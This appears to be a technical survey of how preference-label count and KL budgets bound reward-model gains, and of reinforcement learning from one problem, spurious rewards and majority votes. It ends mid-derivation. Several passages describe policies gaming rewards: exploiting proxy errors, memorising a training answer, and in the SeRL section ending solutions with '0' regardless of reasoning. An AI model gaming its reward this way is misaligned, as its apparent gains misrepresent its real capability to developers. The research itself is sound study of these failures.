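In their model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. When $p$ is high, different prompts share many suitable responses, so labels for one prompt also help with others. Annotators compare $M$ pairs of responses, which are selected without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt used to test the policy.

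The starting policy picks among suitable responses without regard to reward, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy can use the labels, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed a budget $K$. Its average gain over $\mu$, written $\Delta$, satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two terms limits the achievable improvement. A tight divergence budget keeps the policy from making full use of the labels. Increasing the budget doesn't help when there are few labels, because they provide no further information about which responses are good.

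#### The limit from the divergence budget

The proof uses a general inequality. For any quantity $f$, its average under the trained policy obeys

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[f] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\left[e^{f}\right]$$

Let $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. The left side is then $t\Delta$. The starting policy ignores rewards, so $R$ follows the original bell curve, and the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ for a bell curve is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Substituting this and dividing by $t$ gives

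$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This bound holds for every positive $t$ and is tightest when the right side is smallest, at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. The two terms are then equal and add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the same limit that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived for Gaussian rewards.

#### The limit from the data

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels give no information about any others, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than someone who knows the exact gold reward of every compared response and picks the best one that suits the prompt. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the prompt.

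Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of these exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. Since $e^{tZ}$ is either 1 or one of the terms $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$, it can't exceed 1 plus the sum of those terms. Each term has the same bell-curve average as before, which we can call $g = e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Since $g$ is at least 1, averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le 1 + 2pM\,g \le (1+2pM)\,g$$

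The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ therefore leaves

$$\Delta \le \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This has the same form as the divergence inequality, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the smallest value is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The improvement grows slowly because exceptionally good responses are rare under a bell curve. Going from 16 draws to 1,000 less than doubles the average lead of the best response over the mean. The argument already assumes access to the exact rewards, so the upper limit also holds for noisy labels, which can make it harder to reach but can't raise it.

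#### How close a policy can get

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that nearly reaches the upper bound. They pick about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and have annotators compare every pair, which uses all $M$ comparisons and produces a full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about $e^K$ of the suitable ranked responses at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and picks the highest-ranked one. Choosing the best of $s$ random candidates gives a divergence of at most $\log s$, so the policy stays within the divergence limit.

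For large budgets and datasets, its gain is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

The square root inside the logarithm appears because a full ranking takes many comparisons per response. It halves the contribution of $\log M$, so when data is the limiting factor, the gain in this construction is lower than the ceiling by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. The gain of the best possible policy lies between the two.

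### What more labels buy

The table applies the formula to two values of $p$. It gives the ceiling, in standard deviations of gold reward, and the KL divergence at which data becomes the limiting factor.

| Comparisons | Divergence, $p=1$ | Ceiling, $p=1$ | Divergence, $p=0.01$ | Ceiling, $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 | 3.0 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 | 5.3 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.94 | 7.6 | 3.90 |
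| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.16 | 8.7 | 4.17 |

With full overlap, going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on improvement by only about a third. At one dollar per comparison, the additional labels would cost $299,000. Doubling the ceiling reached with 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion comparisons.

Extra labels raise the ceiling by a larger percentage when prompts have less in common. With $p = 0.01$, the same 300-fold increase raises it by 69 percent. But the ceiling is lower at every $M$, because $p$ and $M$ affect it only through their product $pM$, so 100,000 comparisons at $p = 0.01$ give the same ceiling as 1,000 at $p = 1$.

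The formula also suggests that the divergence budget, which limits how far the policy can move, should grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the available improvement unused, while a larger one doesn't increase the maximum improvement and lets an imperfect proxy do more harm.

Nobody knows $p$ for a real set of prompts, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a KL budget than for choosing one from scratch. If a developer has found the best budget for 1,000 comparisons and then increases the total to 10,000, the upper bound implies raising the budget by about 2.3, and the all-pairs construction implies raising it by about half that.

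### The test against a 70-billion-parameter judge

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in total. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, in a single pass.

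The researchers then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n sampling with many values of $n$ and recorded the highest average gold reward. They fitted four formulas to the ten results for each setting, each of the form $a + b\,f(M)$ with $a$ and $b$ free. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the fits explained these shares of the variation:

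| Growth with $M$ | Share explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ are much harder to tell apart. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies, but the difference was not significant for the smallest. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95 to 96 percent of the variation, and $\log M$ fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

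The two formulas are hard to distinguish because they have nearly the same shape over this range, and the difference between them is small for planning purposes. If both curves match the gains at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicts that a further tenfold increase, to 3 million, would add 30 percent of the improvement between those two points, and $\log M$ predicts 37 percent.

Because $a$ and $b$ are free parameters, the fits test the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling. The results held when the researchers replaced best-of-n sampling with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ to approximate the ideal result of KL-penalized training. They also held even though the gold scores were not exactly Gaussian. In the four prompts the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side.

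The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the 600-comparison dataset contains only two prompts. A developer with 600 labels would normally spread them over many more prompts, and might get better results. Each training step also used 600 comparisons, so the smallest run took one step and the largest took 500. Some of the improvement could come from the additional steps. The repeated-pass experiment by Gao and colleagues is evidence against this, but it only covered datasets of 2,000 to 8,000 comparisons.

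Best-of-n sampling with 8,192 responses reaches a KL divergence of about 8. If a proxy trained on many comparisons could produce further gains at a larger divergence, the experiment would not measure them.

### Why the ceiling doesn't predict a decline

The formula puts an upper limit on the gain, but it doesn't imply that the gold reward will fall once the policy exceeds the recommended budget. In the proof, the ideal proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given all the labels. An unusual response that won its only two comparisons would get only a moderately high score. With this proxy, any policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, so increasing the average proxy reward can't lower the average gold reward.

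Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward decline because real reward models fall short of this ideal. They ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Wang, Du and colleagues used one. In a representative run, their gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. The amount of data limits how much improvement is possible, but the quality of the reward model and the strength of the penalty determine how the gold reward changes after its peak.

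### From gold models to people

A gold model's preferences are consistent and may be easier for another language model to learn than those of a varied group of people. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million comparisons derived from votes on a question-and-answer forum. On tests of whether the models could spot flawed responses, the loss fell as a power of the amount of data. On tests of subjective preference, the loss showed no clear trend. The researchers attribute this partly to style, because some of these tests rewarded features such as length, while the models became more neutral about such features as training went on. More comparisons from one group of people may do little to improve predictions of another group's preferences.

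Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, propose a different curve. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on up to 200,000 simulated human choices and fitted its win rate against the original model with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Each doubling of the labels shrinks the remaining share of losses by the same factor. If a single Bradley-Terry reward difference produced this win rate, that difference would grow roughly in proportion to $\log n$, faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. The conversion is only approximate, because the win rate averages over many prompts, but it favors the formula that came a close second in the 70-billion-parameter test. The constants also depend on how developers collect the labels: fewer than 20,000 choices gathered during training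 matched 200,000 gathered beforehand. The ceiling derived by Aouad and colleagues doesn't cover that case, since it assumes that nobody uses earlier labels to decide which pairs to compare next.

Ratings from people can also take the place of the gold model, at least when optimization is very light. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gave more weight to items with high proxy scores and calculated how the average human rating changed. For a small KL divergence $K$, the gain is approximately

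$$A\sqrt{K} + BK, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,c\,\sigma$$

where $c$ is the correlation between proxy and human ratings and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the human ratings. If $B$ is negative, this has the same shape as the best-of-n curve from the gold-model experiments. The researchers estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30 percent of the items, and the formula predicted the gain on the rest better than $A\sqrt{K}$ alone.

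Choi and colleagues tested divergences only up to 0.10. Picking the better of two samples gives a divergence of 0.19, and the budgets in the table for 1,000 comparisons range from 3.0 to 7.6. Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with DPO. The gain, measured by a reward model, was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence.

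## Can reinforcement learning work from a handful of problems with known answers?

In RLVR, a program checks every attempt against a known answer, so there are no reward-model errors to exploit. With few problems, the main danger is memorization. A policy trained on one problem whose answer is 12.8 can earn the full reward by always writing "12.8", without getting better at mathematics.

### Training on a single problem

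Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on a single geometry problem. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is a small model from Alibaba with extra training on mathematical text. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, and its average across six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost the same results, 73.6 and 35.9 percent.

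To choose problems, the researchers first trained on the whole set and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied. This ranking required 1,209 known answers, but the choice of problem was often not critical. Training on a single problem raised MATH-500 accuracy by at least 28 points for 12 of the 14 problems they tried. The other two were a problem whose given answer was wrong and one that was too hard for the model.

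One successful training problem is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could usually do everything except the last step, taking the cube root of 2,048. The recorded answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, since the root is about 12.7. This problem seems unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics.

Accuracy on the training problem approached 100 percent within 100 steps, but test scores kept rising. With the geometry problem, the average score across the six tests rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Signs of overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps with the sail problem and 1,800 with the geometry problem. The model's solutions to the training problem then became unreadable multilingual text mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

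GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that are all correct. Wang and colleagues attribute the learning that continues after this point to an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that encourages varied outputs and so causes occasional mistakes. If one of eight answers is wrong, its advantage is −2.65 and the advantage of each correct answer is +0.38, so a rare mistake produces a strong correction. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after step 150.

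Much of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer properly. About 40 percent of the untrained model's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, which could prevent it from giving a final answer. When the researchers rewarded any response with a readable final answer, right or wrong, training on the sail problem raised accuracy to 65.4 percent. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 72.8 percent. Learning the answer format could alone explain about four-fifths of the gain.

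### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and removed the information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500, with several kinds of reward:

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
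| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were the ones the model gave most often. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding them helped because many were close to the correct ones and a response still needed a readable answer to earn the reward.

Gains from coin-flip rewards are harder to explain, since random rewards should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping rule, which blocks updates that push a token's probability past a limit, often 20 percent above or below its starting value, but allows updates that pull it back. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the pulls from the two sides roughly cancel. A token at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. It can't reach the upper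 limit because no probability can exceed 1, so only the upward pull can occur, and random rewards make likely tokens even likelier. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

This helps only if the model's likely behavior is also good behavior. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65 percent of its MATH-500 responses contained code, and 61 percent of these were correct, compared with 28 percent of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to about 96 percent. Shao and colleagues got much of the benefit without training. They made the model begin each response with a statement that it would use Python, which raised accuracy to 64.4 percent. The same opening reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model, from 36.8 to 8.2 percent.

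### Objections to these results

The large gains depend heavily on the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues tested ten models and found that random and wrong rewards almost never improved the Llama and OLMo models. Training on one problem also usually failed outside the Qwen family. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

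Some models may respond weakly to this training however many problems they get. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 40.8 to 45.8 percent, while training on 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2 percent. Training was unstable in both cases.

Another objection is that the Qwen models' training data may have included the test problems. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems. On a test released after the model, it completed none of the problems exactly.

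Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, long calculations with decimals, that no model could have seen. Training on 700 of them with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The researchers conclude that random rewards mainly help the model retrieve memorized answers. However, these calculations differ a lot from competition problems, so a strategy that helps with one may not help with the other.

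Results on AIME 2025, a contest written after these models' training data ends, are also a reason for caution. In tests by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards had a clear advantage on this contest, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Training on the sail problem raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 4.6 to 7.1 percent, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. But training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it only to 8.3 percent, so we can learn little from this small test about the value of more labels.

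Other researchers doubt that memorization is the whole explanation. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. They find that clipping makes outputs more predictable under such rewards, but that this alone doesn't improve performance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 with random rewards on sequences of random tokens. The final accuracy depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. These inputs contained no real problem to remember, which suggests that random updates can also reinforce general problem-solving behavior. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, calls the cause unresolved because the experiments used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

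The starting scores are also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the figures in seven popular papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardized measurements. Most of the papers had substantially understated how well the models performed before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly tested. The prompt alone can make a large difference. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

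Wang and colleagues had run a test that partly answers this objection. They put the sail problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt, without any training. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 59.0 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 75.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning on the same problem gave 72.8 and 79.2 percent. Training therefore raised accuracy more than a worked example did, but by less than four points for the larger model.

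### Eight problems in three subjects

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested more widely whether models can learn from few problems. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on sets of 8 to 2,048 problems, covering mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They made only one update per batch, so clipping could not explain the gains.

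The researchers had each model attempt every problem 16 times and kept those it solved between 1 and 15 times. They drew problems at random from across this range of difficulty. Random selection avoids handpicking one especially effective problem, but a developer with only eight known answers could not filter a large pool this way.

The study's main measure is the saturation step, the point at which the training reward has almost stopped rising. If $\bar r_t$ is the average reward at step $t$ and $\bar r_{\max}$ is the highest average reward in the run, then

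$$t_{\text{sat}} = \text{the first } t \text{ with } \bar r_t \ge 0.99\,\bar r_{\max}$$

For example, if the average reward peaks at 0.90, training saturates when it first reaches 0.891. Each run lasted 496 steps, and the researchers excluded the last 50 from the search. With eight training problems, they found:

| Training subject | Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 gain by that step, in points |
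|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 32.3 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 7.3 |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 21.0 |
| Graph puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 9.1 |

The paper's appendix gives 42.6 points instead of 32.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B in mathematics, so that figure is uncertain. The gains of the two families are also hard to compare because the Llama models had already been trained to follow instructions, while the Qwen models had not and could gain more by learning the answer format.

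Training on eight science problems raised the Qwen models' MATH-500 scores about as much as training on eight mathematics problems did. The models can hardly have learned competition mathematics from the science problems, so most of this gain must come from learning the answer format or from skills they already had.

For Qwen models trained on mathematics or science, the number of problems hardly affected performance in the training subject. Llama models needed at least 512 problems to generalize well. However, at the step where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's training on eight mathematics problems saturated, training on 2,048 problems had produced no better results on mathematics tests. The larger set helped only later, probably because it takes longer to memorize, so the reward keeps providing a signal.

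After saturation, the models gained little from further training on eight problems. This seems to conflict with the long improvement Wang and colleagues saw, but their runs used an entropy bonus and lasted up to 2,000 steps of eight updates each. Rahman and colleagues made 496 updates without an entropy bonus.

### How fast saturation can signal memorization

A policy can earn the full reward by learning a method that solves the problems or by memorizing the answers. It can memorize eight answers quickly, and once every attempt earns the reward, further training does little to teach it the method.

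A capable model might master eight problems quickly without memorizing the answers, so Rahman and colleagues checked whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, a property they call faithfulness. OpenAI's o3 model scored the reasoning 1 if it led coherently to the answer, 0.5 if it had major gaps and 0 if it didn't support the answer. The score did not depend on whether the answer was correct. At each checkpoint, o3 scored 16 responses to each of eight training problems.

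In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers far less often than Qwen's did. Many of Llama's solutions reached the memorized answer without justifying it. Llama also used a wider variety of approaches than Qwen, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain its poor results. However, when only faithful responses were counted, Llama's were no more varied than Qwen's.

The evidence is weaker in the other subjects. Most correct science answers were faithful for every model, and Qwen and Llama had similar rates on graph puzzles. There, the researchers could distinguish the models only by measuring the variety of their faithful solutions. Two other AI judges agreed with the judge, o3, substantially better than chance, but this check covered only 16 responses, all from a Qwen model.

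### Corrupted answers

Wrong labels provide another test of memorization. Rahman and colleagues took 2,048 problems and replaced the known answers to some of them with the model's most frequent wrong answer to each. If 70 percent of the answers are wrong, a policy that solves every problem correctly earns an average reward of 0.3, and a policy can earn more only by learning wrong answers.

When up to 30 percent of the labels were wrong, test scores stayed close to those from clean labels in most cases. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70 percent of labels wrong. Llama in those subjects and Qwen on graph puzzles got worse once half the labels were wrong. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same regardless of how many labels were wrong, so it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

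The kind of labeling error also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced the answer to the sail problem with 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, MATH-500 accuracy reached only 57.0 percent. When they used a large number that the model never produced, accuracy reached 64.4 percent, about the same as with the entropy bonus alone. A plausible wrong answer does more harm because the model is rewarded for giving it and learns to repeat the mistake, while an answer the model never gives earns no reward and so provides no signal.

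Random errors can still reduce the value of a large dataset. Wang and colleagues introduced such errors into 90 percent of their 1,209 answers, leaving about 120 correct. After training on this dataset, the model averaged 31.2 percent across the six tests, compared with 35.0 percent after training on the sail problem alone.

### Preparing a Llama model to learn from few problems

If earlier training determines whether eight problems are enough, changing that training should change the result. Rahman and colleagues tested this on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which has not had Meta's instruction training. They continued pretraining one copy on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then fine-tuned copies of both on solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems, using either solutions with explicit step-by-step reasoning or only the final write-ups.

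Reinforcement learning on eight problems did not meaningfully improve Meta's instruction-tuned version. It did improve models trained on explicit reasoning, modestly without the extra pretraining and much more with it. Models trained only on final write-ups failed to generalize from eight problems, even after the extra pretraining. Combining extra pretraining with explicit reasoning also worked best when 70 percent of labels were corrupted and when majority votes replaced known answers. It slowed saturation and produced the most faithful reasoning.

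This is stronger evidence than the comparison between Qwen and Llama because all the fine-tuned models started from the same base model. It shows that preparation can make a small set of problems useful, but not that faithfulness was the cause. The explicit solutions contained almost four times as many tokens as the write-ups, and learning from them may have improved the model in other ways.

The preparation also required far more supervision than the final stage. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers, so they relied on 43,500 checked solutions before training on eight problems. Developers can reuse such solutions where they exist, but in a subject without them, eight known answers would not be enough to repeat this experiment.

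### Do few labels draw out existing abilities?

Rahman and colleagues also measured the share of MATH-500 problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight mathematics problems raised its average accuracy by 29.7 percentage points, but raised this share by only 2.6 points. The model could already solve nearly all of the MATH-500 problems occasionally, and training mainly made it succeed more often. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share rose by 13.2 points, so existing ability explains less of its improvement, although formatting problems may also have hidden some of that ability.

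This, together with the transfer from science to mathematics and the Llama intervention, is good evidence that a few labels mostly draw out abilities from earlier training. The evidence that these are general reasoning abilities is weaker, because answer format and memorized test problems account for an unknown share of the Qwen results. The experiments also used small models, mainly on mathematics and science, and the results may differ for larger models or for tasks such as programming.

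Reinforcement learning may do more when more answers are known. In the arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues, training on 700 problems with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above the untrained model's best score among 16 attempts. The model could already do the individual operations, but it became much better at combining them into long calculations.

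## Why can a model's majority answer replace the correct one in training?

When nobody knows the answers to the training problems, a developer can have the model answer each problem many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Training on these majority answers often improves a model nearly as much as training on known answers, even when many of the majority answers are wrong.

### One training step with 16 samples

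Suppose the policy's solutions to a problem end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and $\hat a$ is the most frequent of these. The majority-vote reward for solution $j$ is

$$r_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the policy writes 16 solutions. If seven end in 12 and no other answer is as common, those seven get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Grading against the correct answer would give the same rewards, so GRPO would make the same update.

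Now suppose that five solutions end in 10, three end in 12, and the other eight end in eight different answers. The vote picks 10, which is wrong:

| Final answer | Solutions | Vote reward | Advantage from vote | Correct reward | Advantage from correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | +1.48 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | −0.67 | 1 | +2.08 |
| Eight others | 8 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.48 |

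Half of the rewards are still right, because eight solutions match neither the voted answer nor the correct one and would be marked wrong either way. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect a "lucky hit". On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the initial majority answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right only 37 percent of the time, but 92 percent of the rewards were the same as they would have been with the correct answers. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6 percent of its responses.

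Lucky hits limit the damage from a wrong label, but they can't make that label train the model toward the right answer. In the table, the update still makes the three correct solutions less likely.

### Training on unanswered test questions

Zuo and colleagues used the majority-vote reward for test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which a model trains on a test's own questions, without the answers, before taking the test. For each question, the policy generates 64 responses. All of them vote, and GRPO trains on 32. The policy votes again whenever it returns to a question, so the labels can improve along with the model. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct responses:

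| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7 | 73.0 | 7.7 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 | 83.4 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8 | 83.2 | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3 | 89.3 | 26.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6 | 63.7 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 40.8 | 51.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers improved its score almost as much as training it on the correct answers to the same test questions. Training on one test also raised its scores on others, so the model did more than memorize the majority answers.

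Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer, as in the experiments with a single training problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 620. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) also found smaller gains in *TTVS* when they applied TTRL to models that could already follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 70.4 to 77.6 percent on MATH-500, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8 to 51.0 percent. Bai and colleagues warn that a model may overfit the wording of a fixed set of questions. When they also had the model rephrase the questions during training, the Qwen model reached 79.4 percent.

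Rahman and colleagues had less success with majority voting. They trained several models on 1,024 problems for longer, and only a Qwen model specialized in mathematics improved. A general Qwen model gained at first and then collapsed.

### Generating the problems as well

TTRL needs problems but not their answers. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with only 500 problems from a mathematics training set and had the model write more. At each step, the model sees a few example problems, some from the original 500 and some it wrote earlier, and writes new ones. A filter removes problems that are too similar to existing ones, are too long or too short, or refer to pictures. The model then answers each remaining problem 16 times, and the filter keeps the problem only if 20 to 80 percent of the responses give the majority answer.

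Without that last condition, the Llama model learned to end its solutions with the answer 0 regardless of its reasoning, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell to 11.6 percent.

With the full filter, SeRL raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 47.6 to 52.6 percent on MATH-500 over three rounds of 7,500 problems each. One round of training on 7,500 existing problems with known answers gave 49.7 percent. This comparison favors SeRL, which had three times as much training and had reached 48.6 percent after its first round.

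Fang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, with one round on the same 7,500 problems and only the source of the labels changed:

| Model and test | Before | Known answers | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 47.6 | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, problems with tables | 46.4 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.4 |

The MATH-500 results are weak evidence that majority answers can replace correct ones, because even training on known answers barely helped there. The table problems are better evidence, because training on majority votes matched the gain of more than 20 points from known answers.

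Having a model judge its own work directly was less effective than voting. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored its solutions against a written rubric and trained on the resulting preferences with DPO, its MATH-500 accuracy fell to 32.7 percent after three rounds. But voting suits fewer tasks. Fang and colleagues note that it may not work for creative writing, which has no single final answer, or for proofs, where the reasoning matters more than the final answer.

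### How can accuracy rise above the initial vote?

A vote over the policy's own samples adds no outside information about a problem. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states formally that the vote-based reward can't contain more information about correctness than the responses themselves. For a single problem, training on the vote makes the most common answer more common. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this helps only while the correct answer is the majority answer.

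If this were all that happened, the best result would be a policy that always gave its initial majority answer. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) observe that TTRL does better. Before training, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 64 samples was right for 66.4 percent of MATH-500 problems. After training, it was right for 85.2 percent, and the model's individual responses were right more often than the initial majority answer had been.

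Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect, in which training on some problems corrected some of the majority answers to others. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes and tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data. The majority answer was initially wrong for 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right for 13 of these, or 20 percent. When they compared two sets of samples from the same model, chance alone corrected only 7 percent.

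In SeRL, however, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 did not keep rising from round to round, although individual responses improved.

### All the problems share one update

To explain these results, Wilson and colleagues look at a whole batch of problems instead of one at a time. Each problem has a gradient, which is the direction in the space of model parameters that most quickly raises the reward on that problem. The algorithm adds up the gradients of all $B$ problems in the batch and then changes the parameters once:

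$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update for one problem also affects its output for the others. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the output for that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient did. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in its output.

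A wrong label has little influence even on its own problem. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems that the model sometimes solved but whose majority answer was wrong. The update from the whole batch still made correct responses more likely for 82 percent of these problems, according to a first-order estimate.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

The effect of wrong labels depends on how their errors add up across the batch. Let $G_{\text{correct}}$ be the update from known answers and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update from majority votes on the same responses. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

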